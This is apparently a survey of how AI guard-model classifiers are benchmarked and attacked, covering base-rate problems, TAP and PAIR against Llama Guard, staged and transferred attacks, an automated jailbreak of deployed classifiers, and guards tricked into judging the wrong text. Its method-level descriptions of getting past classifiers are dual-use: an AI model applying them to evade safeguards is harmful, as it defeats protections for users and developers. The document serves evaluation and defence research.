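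*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains each malicious-prompt classifier on all but one of its datasets and tests it on the one left out. This is stricter than an ordinary random split. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so with a random split a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

### Prompts written to beat something else

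An attacker who can't study a classifier can still try prompts that worked on another model. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two moderation tools from OpenAI. The attack targets systems in which a language model writes several candidate answers and another component picks the best. An automated search rewrites a forbidden request until the candidate answers are similar to each other and comply with it.

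The search did not involve the guard models. Nahin and colleagues then ran the finished prompts through the four classifiers. On average, about 82% still passed in the setting where the search had used Llama 3.1 8B and the system picked the best of several answers. The older of OpenAI's two tools let the most through.

The 82% doesn't show how much the rewriting helped, because Nahin and colleagues don't compare it with the pass rate for the original requests. Some of those might have passed anyway, since they include fraud and hacking, for which OpenAI's moderation tool, at least in its 2022 form, had no category. In Young's test, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly four-fifths of harmful prompts. The section on guard models also gives no false positive rate, so the classifiers' thresholds may have been lenient.

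To succeed, a prompt that passes an input classifier must also get a harmful answer from the model. In the main experiment with the same source model and method, the search got harmful answers to 46.5% of requests. If the classifiers were tested on those same prompts, between about 28% and 47% would both pass a typical one of these classifiers and get a harmful answer, depending on how much the two sets of successes overlap. An output classifier might stop some of those attacks.

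### Benchmarks of guard models in 2026

A guard model can look better than another simply because it flags more prompts, both harmful and harmless. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts and ranked them by recall, the share of harmful prompts that a model flags. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 84.0%, while the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 33.3%. Harsh and colleagues argue that recall is the critical measure because missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content.

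The false positive rates, which can be calculated from the published recall and precision, suggest a different conclusion. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, but also published its results with that label counted as safe.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | about 46% |
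| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | about 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | about 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | about 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | about 7% |

The winning setting flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts, which would make a chatbot unusable. At a false positive rate of about 7%, Qwen3Guard still caught almost twice as many harmful prompts as gpt-oss-safeguard, so it was the better classifier on this test. But the fair comparison is 46.8% against 24.9%, not 84.0% against 24.9%. (A diagram in the paper implies higher false positive rates for several of the other models, though it doesn't match the paper's own accuracy figures.)

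The test also mostly measures toxicity rather than misuse. About 73% of the harmful prompts are snippets of web text from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, labeled harmful because Perspective, a comment-moderation tool, scored them above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the benchmark's prompts would count as unsafe, and with a cut-off of 0.7, only 24.5% would.

Guard models whose policy differs from Perspective's score lower for following their own. Llama Guard 4, for example, caught 12% of the profanity but about 81% of the material on violence and on suicide. The benchmark also includes 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse. Qwen3Guard caught only 54.5% of these, while the four models ranked just below it caught all of them. This had almost no effect on Qwen3Guard's overall score because the benchmark contains so few of these prompts.

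Other public datasets have questionable labels too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English benchmark labels prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Its developers checked the labels against their own policy, which favours their own model, but passing that request is not an error by most standards.

### Other languages

Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), much of the multilingual training data for such guard models is machine-translated from English. PolyGuardPrompts, a common test in 17 languages, also consists partly of translations. A guard model can do well on translated requests and still miss slang or local forms of abuse that never appeared in the English originals.

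Performance varies by language, even on translations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its multilingual model missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. In *Exstill* (2026), Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 56.3 on prompts in five non-English languages, compared with 88.3 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Both sets of results come from developers testing their own guard models, but developers are unlikely to exaggerate the weaknesses they report in their own models.

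Thresholds also complicate these comparisons. Qwen3Guard-8B has a strict mode and a loose mode, which differ in how they treat the "controversial" label. *SingGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B caught 83% of the prompts in RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, in strict mode and 35% in loose mode. Llama Guard 3 caught 29%. The gap between the two models is therefore 54 percentage points or 6, depending on the mode. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with written policies, reports recall and false positive rates separately, which makes the effect of a threshold easier to see.

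### When almost everything is harmless

Suppose a product handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate of 1%:

**Correct flags: 10 × 90% = 9**

**False alarms: 999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000**

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If every flag leads to a refusal, the system refuses about 10,000 harmless exchanges. If a human reviews the flags instead, they have to read about 10,009 exchanges to find 9 harmful ones.

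If the same classifier is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, it catches 450 of the harmful ones and flags 5 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 94.5%, and 98.9% of its flags are right. Only the share of harmful prompts has changed, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2.

A balanced test can also steer developers towards the wrong improvement. Compare two possible upgrades to this classifier:

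| Change to the classifier | Accuracy on the balanced test | Effect on a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rises from 90% to 100% | 94.5% → 99.5% | 1 more harmful exchange caught |
| False positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 94.5% → 94.95% | about 9,000 fewer false alarms |

The second upgrade barely changes the test score, though it is the only one most users would notice. A developer worried about a catastrophic weapon might still prefer the first, because one missed exchange could matter more than 9,000 refusals. Accuracy on a balanced test doesn't measure what each upgrade would do in use, so a developer can't use it to choose between them.

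Measuring accuracy on real traffic wouldn't help either. In this example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, compared with about 99% for the one that catches nine of the ten harmful exchanges. *StepGuard* (2026), which tested guard models on records of AI agents' actions, shows a milder version of this problem. Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 54.7% accuracy, which looks close to chance, but its F1 was only 19.1%, so it did very badly at finding the unsafe records.

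False alarms outnumber misses even when harmful text is fairly common. In the multilingual test of *HaloGuard 2.0*, 16.6% of the answers were unsafe. The model missed about 7% of the unsafe answers (360) and flagged about 6% of the safe ones (1,482).

Balanced sets are still useful for comparing classifiers. Hu (2026) combined seven public benchmarks into one balanced test, Safety-Flag, and ran six general language models and four guard models on the same items. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of harmful to harmless examples, as long as the examples of each kind stay the same. A developer can therefore take both from a balanced test and work out the number of false alarms for their own traffic. But the harmless examples need to resemble that traffic. In *Exstill*, gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts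 that had been chosen because they sound harmful. Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversation, but they matter for users such as toxicologists and crime novelists, whose harmless prompts may sound harmful.

### What a fixed set can measure

Fixed sets are good for finding gaps in coverage. If a guard model misses most plain requests in one category or language, a misuser can get past it without any skill, and the developer knows what to add to the training data. Sharma and colleagues recommend running a set of old attacks on each new version, because a classifier can improve overall while getting worse against one type of jailbreak.

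Fixed sets can also show which of two classifiers catches more known misuse, provided both have the same false positive rate on the same harmless text. Anthropic's comparison tested the whole guarded system and counted harmful answers, so it gives good evidence that the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that succeeded against Claude without them, including attacks built with techniques they hadn't been trained on.

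An attack success rate of 4.4% on a fixed set is an average over prompts that Anthropic chose, and the roughly 250 attempts that succeeded could share a single reusable trick. Sharma and colleagues found that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions, but they checked only the transformations already in the set. When Anthropic let the public attack a similar system for a week in February 2025, with feedback on every attempt, one team found a universal jailbreak.

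## Tests with automated attacks that adapt to the guarded system

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, an automated attack adjusts its next attempt after each refusal, and it can make hundreds of attempts without a person's help. Researchers can measure how much protection a classifier adds against such an attack by running it on the same model with and without the classifier.

### TAP against Llama Guard

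A later version of *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of this kind, with target models released as late as May 2024. The paper's attack, TAP, uses two language models besides the target. An attacker model proposes several rewordings of a forbidden request. An evaluator model discards those that are no longer requests for the same thing, and TAP sends the rest to the target model. The evaluator then scores each answer from 1 to 10. TAP starts each new round from the highest-scoring attempts and stops when an answer scores 10 or the rounds run out.

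Much of TAP's success comes from trying several rewordings at once. When Mehrotra and colleagues limited it to one at a time, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though the limited version sent more queries.

In the test of a guarded system, the original Llama Guard checked each answer together with the reworded prompt, so it worked as an exchange classifier. If Llama Guard judged the exchange unsafe, TAP received a refusal instead of the answer. TAP could adapt to the classifier without detecting it, because the evaluator gives refusals a low score and the search moves away from any wording that Llama Guard blocks.

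The test used 50 forbidden requests and nine target models. The last two columns give the average number of prompts that TAP sent to the system for each request.

| Target model | Success, no guard | Success, Llama Guard | Queries, no guard | Queries, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 84% | 23.1 | 23.0 |
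| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 22.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 16.2 | 50.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 78% | 16.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 90% | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 116.2 | 107.9 |

TAP's average success rate across the nine targets fell from about 78% to 73%, and its average number of queries rose from about 35 to 40. It kept about 94% of its successes. In Anthropic's test with fixed attacks, only about 5% of the attempts that beat Claude also got past the classifiers. The two tests also used different classifiers, topics and judges, so they don't show how much of this gap comes from adaptation.

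Each percentage is based on 50 requests, so its standard error is about 5 points, or about 7 for rates near 50% and less for rates near 0% or 100%. Most of the changes in the table are small enough to be chance, including the three cases where the guarded model looks easier to attack. Only PaLM 2's fall of 20 points is clearly too large to be chance. The average fall of 5 points has a standard error of about 2 if the results for different targets are independent, so Llama Guard probably stopped some attacks, though not many.

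On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded as often as before but needed three times as many queries, 50 instead of 16. The success rate alone would not have shown this difference. A program can still easily send 50 queries, but a developer who watches for accounts with many refused requests is more likely to notice 50 attempts than 16.

### Problems with the test

GPT-4 both steered the search and judged whether it had succeeded. A search that keeps whatever GPT-4 scores highly will tend to find answers that GPT-4 overrates, as well as answers that are really harmful. Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled answers by hand and found broadly similar results for the unguarded models.

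The tests cut each answer off at 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. A successful attack therefore produced only the opening of a compliant answer, which may not have been detailed enough to use. The cutoff could also have made dangerous answers harder for Llama Guard to detect, because they often start with harmless background.

The requests cover 32 categories of harm, and Llama Guard's policy has six. Llama Guard is following its policy when it allows an answer to a request outside those six. A test of the classifier's robustness should first check that it blocks plain answers to the same requests, since otherwise an attack can succeed without fooling it.

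Llama-2-7B's low rates show that testing with a single attack can be misleading. TAP succeeded on 4% of requests to the unguarded model, but this reflected TAP's limits more than the model's resistance. GCG, an attack that uses a model's weights to guide its search, succeeded on 54%, though it needed about 256,000 queries for each request.

All nine targets and the first Llama Guard are obsolete. The result is still useful as history because it shows that an unmodified general-purpose search could get around a guard model with little extra effort.

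### Did Llama Guard do better against a simpler search?

PAIR, the earlier attack that TAP builds on, revises one prompt at a time instead of comparing several. Llama Guard appears to have reduced PAIR's success much more than TAP's. Across the eight targets below, PAIR's average success rate fell from 58% to 47%, while TAP's fell from 78% to about 72%.

| Target model | Success, no guard | Success, Llama Guard | Queries, no guard | Queries, Llama Guard |
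|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 72% | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 4% | 60.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39% | 39.6 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 22% | 47.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 76% | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 86% | 48% | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 68% | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 48% | 55.0 | 50.8 |

The obvious reading is that a classifier helps more against a weaker attacker. That may well be true, but the query counts make this a poor demonstration of it. PAIR stops when it succeeds or when its budget runs out, so every failure should use the whole budget. It failed on every request to the unguarded Llama 2 and averaged 60 queries, which suggests a budget of 60. It failed on 96% of requests to the guarded Llama 2, and if each of those failures had used 60 queries, the average would have been at least:

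**0.96 × 60 = 57.6 queries**

The published average is 15.7 queries. Unless Mehrotra and colleagues counted queries differently in the two experiments, PAIR stopped much earlier with the guard in place. The counts for Vicuna, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and PaLM 2, the four targets where PAIR's success fell most, have the same problem.

The query counts for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus hardly changed with Llama Guard. PAIR's success on GPT-4o changed little or not at all, but its success on Claude doubled. Llama Guard could only withhold answers, so it probably didn't make Claude easier to attack. The increase more likely came from chance or some other change between the two experiments, and either could have affected the results for the other targets too.

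### Stronger classifiers against attacks that don't adapt

TAP searched for a way past the target model and the classifier together, but it had no information about which of them had refused. McKenzie and colleagues tested an attacker that has this information.

McKenzie and colleagues built their guarded systems around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tried six classifiers in turn, each checking both the input and the output. Four were dedicated guard models: WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma. The other two, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, were general models with no special training for moderation. The researchers gave these two a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), asked whether each text was harmful, and calculated a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

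Every system used the strict setting described earlier, which refuses 15% of harmless queries. McKenzie and colleagues drew those queries partly from ordinary dialogue and partly from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The systems might therefore refuse a smaller share of everyday messages.

The researchers began with three attacks that don't adapt to the system. The strongest, PAP, rewrites a forbidden request using persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic or expert authority. It counted as successful if any of its 40 versions of a request worked.

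Most of the dedicated guard models did badly even against these attacks. Many did worse on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT. ClearHarm is a set of requests about weapons that have no legitimate use, while StrongREJECT covers a wider range of harms and includes more ambiguous requests. The prompted Gemma 2 model did best overall, beating even ShieldGemma, which Google made by fine-tuning the same base model. It cut PAP's success on ClearHarm to 0%.

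This result doesn't show that training a guard model is a waste of time, because the experiment put some of the guard models at a disadvantage. McKenzie and colleagues wanted output classifiers that saw only the answer, so that an attacker couldn't influence them directly through the prompt. Where a guard model expected both the user's message and the answer, they left the message blank, which withheld context that Llama Guard, for instance, had learned to use. The comparison fairly measures how well these models work as pure output classifiers, but some of them would normally see the user's message too.

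### Attacking one component at a time

None of the versions of ClearHarm requests that PAP produced had succeeded against the Gemma 2 system. McKenzie and colleagues then attacked it with STACK, short for "staged attack", which finds an attack that works on each component separately and combines these attacks in one message. They assumed an attacker who can't see any scores or internal calculations, but can tell whether a refusal came from the input classifier, the target model or the output classifier.

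PAP supplied the rewordings that got the target model to comply. An automated search then looked for a way past the input classifier that would work on many requests, and a second search did the same for the output classifier. The attacker can't send text directly to the output classifier, so the second search had to work through the target model's answers.

STACK got harmful answers to 71% of the ClearHarm requests from the same system against which PAP had a 0% success rate. The classifiers had blocked every PAP rewording that worked on the model, but mostly because nobody had yet looked for rewordings that would also get past the classifiers.

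The 71% comes from the best of four finished attacks. Reporting the best one is fair, because a real attacker would also keep it. The differences between the four show that solutions to separate components don't always work well together. STACK also got fewer harmful answers from the unguarded model than PAP did, because the parts meant for the classifiers sometimes distracted the target from the question. The classifiers therefore still had some value, since they forced the attacker to run a long search and accept a lower success rate.

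McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the search cost only around $1,000, for 507 hours on an H100, a type of data-centre chip. That excludes the considerable cost of developing the method and trying settings that didn't work. Someone who already had a working version could repeat the attack for about $1,000, but a newcomer would have to spend much more time and money.

### Practising on a stand-in

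Hiding the source of each refusal would prevent this version of STACK, so McKenzie and colleagues tried a second version that doesn't need that information. The attacker uses a stand-in system they fully control to develop the part of the attack that targets the classifiers, then applies the result to the real system.

The stand-in used Qwen3 classifiers with a simple prompt, and the real system used Gemma 2 classifiers with a more elaborate one. The transferred attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests and cost about $30 in computing. It sent at most 40 queries per request to the real system, so a developer monitoring traffic would have much less to notice than with the staged search.

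However, the 33% result required a little more access than the scenario allows. To save time, the researchers chose their best candidates by testing them on the real system's components individually. An attacker could in principle test candidates on the whole system instead, but that would take more queries and might not find the same ones.

The stand-in and the real classifiers were also fairly similar. Both were general language models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, prompted to answer yes or no. An attack might transfer less well to a classifier that a company had trained on its own private data, such as Anthropic's. The experiment shows that attacks can transfer between two different models, but not how often to expect this elsewhere.

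### Classifiers that read an answer as it appears

All the output classifiers in this experiment read the finished answer, but many chat products check an answer while the target model is still writing it. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test their attacks on such a system, and the difference could matter a great deal.

The staged attack gets past an output classifier by making the model's answer include text that misleads the classifier. A streaming classifier judges the answer as it is generated, so it may stop a harmful answer before misleading text at the end appears. The transferred attack worked only with the misleading text at the end, so the researchers expect it to fail against streaming classifiers.

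Streaming may also let an attacker see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. The attacker could try to collect enough of these openings to put together most of the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that few of the answers cut off by their classifier were still harmful, but they examined each answer separately, so their result doesn't rule out this attack.

### Hiding which component refused

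McKenzie and colleagues recommend making a classifier's refusals look like the target model's own. At the time of their work, Anthropic's API showed when a classifier had blocked a request to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave no such notice, but an attacker could infer a block from indirect clues over several queries. The researchers report that attacking components separately exposed weaknesses in both systems, so the approach isn't limited to small open models.

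A fixed refusal message is an obvious clue that a classifier caused the refusal, because a target model usually words its own refusals differently each time. The developer can instead prompt the target model to write a refusal whenever a classifier blocks something. Response time is another clue if the input classifier can end the process early, because blocked requests then return faster than those that reach the target model. The developer can prevent this by running every stage even after an earlier one has blocked the request. This wastes some computation, but only on blocked requests, which should be rare in ordinary traffic.

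Hiding the source of a refusal is harder in a streaming system. When an answer stops mid-sentence, the user can guess that an output classifier stopped it, whatever message follows. Developers could show the answer in larger blocks or delay it slightly, but the product would feel somewhat less responsive.

Uniform refusals also make false alarms harder for honest users to deal with. A chemist whose harmless question is blocked can't tell whether the model refused it or a classifier flagged it by mistake. She might want to know this so that she can rephrase the question or appeal. The developer can still privately record the source of each refusal and use it when reviewing complaints.

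Because of the transfer result, McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers not to release the weights of their classifier or a similar one, or offer either as a public moderation service, where anyone could practise attacks on it. Training the classifier on private data or starting from an unreleased model would also make an attacker's substitute for it less accurate.

This advice is awkward for anyone who relies on an open guard model. If a company puts the standard Llama Guard 4 in front of its chatbot, any attacker can download the same classifier instead of building an approximate copy. He can then search for attacks on his own computer without sending the company any suspicious messages. If the company fine-tunes the model privately, the attacker's copy no longer matches it exactly, but an attack that works on the public version may still work on the fine-tuned one.

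Openness also helps defenders, because outside researchers can find weaknesses only in systems they can study. Developers can compromise by publishing test results while restricting access to the classifier, or by giving full access only to trusted testers.

### Retesting published detectors

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

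Four of the 12 defenses were separate detectors for prompt injection. Three of these, Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. An automated search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of the others. Human attackers also beat all four.

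Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, and the detectors could have caught them only by raising many more false alarms. Whether an instruction to delete a file is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, which a detector often can't tell from the text. Directions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever wrote them, so high attack success rates against injection detectors are weak evidence about classifiers that detect weapons instructions.

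The search also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, whereas a commercial chatbot would normally reveal much less. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker generous resources to test whether each defence could be broken at all, and they say they weren't measuring how hard it was. Their results refute claims of near-perfect protection, but they don't show whether a classifier increases the time an attack takes from an hour to a month.

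The researchers found that adding more detectors didn't solve the underlying problem, because their attacks still got past several at once. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They also warn against relying on a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, because an automated attack can end up fooling the judge instead of the defence. To rule this out, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

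### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

The classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their products are harder to attack than small public detectors, and they give attackers less information. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search, BPJ, that got past both companies' classifiers in 2026. The only feedback it used from them was whether each attempt had been blocked.

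The attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the target models' own refusals, UK AISI used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and noted that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop. The researchers then asked biological misuse questions that the search hadn't used and scored the answers against lists of technical details.

| System | Average score | Best of 50 attempts per question | Queries in the search | Cost |
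|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitutional classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | about $330 |
| The same, with better prompting of the target | 68% | 80.4% | 660,000 | about $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | about $210 |

The average score against Anthropic's system was 0% before the attack. The scores measure technical detail, not attack success rates, so 25.5% doesn't mean that a quarter of the questions got a full answer. Better prompting raised the score to 68%, which shows that much of the missing detail depended on getting better answers from the target model once the attack had got past the classifier.

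Both companies confirmed the main claim. Anthropic said BPJ was the first fully automated attack it knew of to succeed against its classifiers without inside access, and that the result would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme. OpenAI said it was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-made attack. Both have since developed specific countermeasures and are still testing them with UK AISI.

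The low dollar cost understates how hard these systems are to break. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant mainly to stop less skilled people, who would struggle to build such an attack. The published account omits some details of the algorithm and all of the text it found.

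The number of queries is a bigger obstacle for an ordinary attacker. UK AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Suppose that a developer closes an account after 100 blocked messages, and that half of the 660,000 queries in the search were blocked (both assumptions are invented). The attacker would then need:

**330,000 ÷ 100 = 3,300 accounts**

The attacker would have to open those accounts without the developer noticing their similar activity. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect the search, because each attempt may look like an isolated mistake. UK AISI therefore doubts that better classifiers alone would stop BPJ, and recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions.

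BPJ also shows a limit of making all refusals look the same. An attacker who already has a reliable jailbreak for the target model can assume that most refusals come from the classifier. Hiding the source of a refusal helps most when the model and the classifier are both hard to get past. In this case, the target model was easy to jailbreak, and one bit of information per attempt was enough to get past the classifier.

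### A defender's own adaptive tests

Developers of new safeguards increasingly include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that updates itself as new attacks appear. The system compares each prompt with a library of about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, then compares the answer with a library of harmful answers. When the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to the library of jailbreak prompts.

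Before testing adaptive attacks, Chang and colleagues measured the system on prompts from existing attacks, including TAP and PAIR. They chose three target models with weak safety training so that the effect of the external safeguard would be clear. The ranges below cover all three models.

| Safeguard | TAP prompts detected | PAIR prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 78–91% | 70–77% | 1.6% |
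| Llama Guard 4 | 49–56% | 49–67% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 36–39% | 40–54% | 2.2% |

GuardrailAgent detected far more attacks than Llama Guard 4 but raised more false alarms. Lowering Llama Guard 4's threshold until it raised as many false alarms might have closed some of the gap. The library of summaries included the papers that introduced TAP and PAIR, so these attacks weren't new to GuardrailAgent.

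TAP and PAIR produced these prompts by attacking the target models, without any feedback from GuardrailAgent, so the prompts were a fixed set. GuardrailAgent's detection rate of 78% to 91% on them is a poor guide to how it would do if TAP attacked it directly, as TAP did with Llama Guard.

Chang and colleagues directly estimated how often safeguards miss attacks that have already succeeded against the target model. They took the prompts that got a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, one of the three targets, and ran both checks on them.

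| Safeguard | Missed by the input check | Share of those misses caught by the output check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 56.2% | 3.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 35.2% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 11.5% |

In each case, using the same kind of safeguard to check the output caught less than a sixth of the attacks that the input check had missed. AutoDefense, another system based on language models, checks only outputs and caught 47.3% of all these attacks. It might have caught more of the attacks missed by the input check than the second check did, but the study didn't try such combinations.

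Chang and colleagues ran two adaptive tests on GuardrailAgent's input check. In one, they tried to make the check give an uncertain verdict by adding instructions to the jailbreak prompts. The check detected 93.1% of the prompts without these instructions and between 85.9% and 93.1% with them, depending on the type of instruction. The researchers saw no case where the instructions reliably controlled the verdict, and they attribute the lower detection to the added text making the prompts look less like known attacks. The most effective type of instruction about doubled the share of prompts that got through, from 6.9% to 14.1%, though the added text may also have made some of those prompts less effective against the target.

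In the other test, a language model replaced words with synonyms until a prompt no longer resembled anything in the library. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the library this way, 48 got past the whole input check, and 20 led to a harmful answer.

| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Got past the input check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Obtained a harmful answer | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since evading the library seems to weaken an attack in other ways. But an adaptive attack that succeeds less often than the unadapted one is a weak test, because a real attacker could go back to the original prompt and succeed at least 4.9% of the time. The search also had the wrong goal. It stopped as soon as a prompt no longer resembled the library's entries, without checking whether the rest of the system would accept it or whether the target would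 still answer.

A stronger test would run TAP or a staged attack with GuardrailAgent in place and let the search learn from GuardrailAgent's refusals. GuardrailAgent would also be learning, by adding attempts to its library. In separate experiments that relied on this feedback alone, it soon recognised attacks built on fixed templates but did much worse on TAP and PAIR, whose prompts vary more between attempts.

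## Experiments on weaknesses the classifier itself brings

A classifier can give an attacker a second target in two senses. First, it is another obstacle. An attacker who gets past it still has to get an answer from the target model, just as he would without the classifier. Second, it creates a new harm. For example, if someone can make it block a clinic's harmless questions, the clinic might have been better off with the target model alone.

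The staged attacks in the previous section defeat a classifier by exploiting weaknesses in the first sense. A developer can tolerate many of these, because a defeated classifier wastes only the resources used to run it. Weaknesses in the second sense are more serious because they can make the guarded system worse than an unguarded one.

### Guard models that judge the wrong text

A guard model reads its instructions and the text it judges as a single stream of words. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studied an attack that adds text imitating the guard's prompt, so that the guard judges a harmless passage instead of the harmful request. The request stays in the message unchanged, so the target model receives it if the guard lets the message through.

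The main tests used Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters that the French company Mistral announced in August 2026. Kanwat counted only requests that the guard flagged when there was no attack. In the first set, the attack got all 75 such requests past the guard, while telling the guard to disregard the request got none past. In a smaller test, the attack stopped working when the added passage was itself harmful, which suggests that the guard was classifying the passage. The usual defence of telling a guard to ignore planted instructions made no difference, probably because the attack doesn't depend on an instruction.

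Kanwat also tried 52 kinds of this attack on five guard models. The best kind for each guard got at least 93% of the requests it normally flagged past it. Picking the best of 52 afterwards overstates the attack's success, but a version chosen before the final tests still got between 72% and 100% through. These results include gpt-oss-safeguard, which keeps the policy in a separate part of the prompt that users can't write to. On Llama Guard 3, harmless text that didn't imitate the prompt was enough to get 41% through, so part of that guard's failure has a simpler cause.

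### Repairing the guard by training

Kanwat retrained Shieldstral on examples of the attack. The original guard first scored each part of an attacked text separately, as well as the whole text, and the new guard learned to match the highest score:

**training target = the highest of the original guard's scores for the whole text and for each part alone**

Suppose the original guard scores a harmful request at 0.99, the harmless passage at 0.01 and the two together at 0.02 (the numbers are invented). The training target for the combined text is 0.99, so the new guard learns to flag it. Kanwat also tried using two reserved tokens, which no user can type, to mark where the user's text begins and ends.

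The attacks in the table came from families left out of training, with new harmless passages.

| Version of Shieldstral | Attacked requests cleared | Harmful requests caught, no attack | Harmless structured text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Boundary marks only | 76.8% | 47.8% | 6.8% |
| Original plus a list of suspicious patterns | 23.2% | 47.9% | 58.6% |
| Training only | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.0% |
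| Training and boundary marks | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.8% |

The marks had no effect on their own, because the original guard had not been trained to interpret them, and they added almost nothing after training. The list of patterns stopped every attack it was written for but missed most attacks with labels in other languages. It also blocked more than half of the harmless forms, chat logs and similar documents in the last column.

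Training restored the guard's ordinary performance but did not improve it. The original guard caught only 47% of the harmful requests in the test, so either guard would miss more than half of them even without an attack. If the attack gets three-quarters of the caught requests past the original guard, and the requests it already missed still get through, that guard stops about 12% of all harmful requests under attack. The trained guard stops about 46%.

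Two other ways of training on the same examples also cut the attack's success to about 2% or less, but they created a new weakness. Guards trained in these ways had learned to discount whatever followed an imitation of their prompt, so an attacker could put the harmful text there. The original guard flagged every such message in the test, while these two guards flagged 0.8% and about 8%. A guard trained with Kanwat's preferred method flagged at least 95%. A developer who tested only the original attack would have judged all three training methods successful.

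The repair also caused more false alarms on another guard, Llama Guard 3. It cut the attack's success rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but raised the share of harmless messages flagged for containing similar structure from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat could not explain the increase.

### When the attacker can see the guard's score

An adaptive attacker could still get most requests past the trained guard. Kanwat used an automated search that received the guard's score after every attempt and could make up to 300 attempts per request. The search got 47 of 50 requests past the guard with training only, and 34 of 50 past the guard with both training and boundary marks. This was the only test where the marks clearly helped, though it compared just one training run of each guard. Most of the successful attacks used an arrangement found in less than 2% of the attacked training examples, so broader training might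 stop some of them.

Harmless text alone, chosen by the same search, was enough for 26 of the 47 requests. About half of the remaining weakness therefore doesn't depend on imitating the prompt. It seems to be a more general tendency for this small guard's score to drop when the right harmless text surrounds a request.

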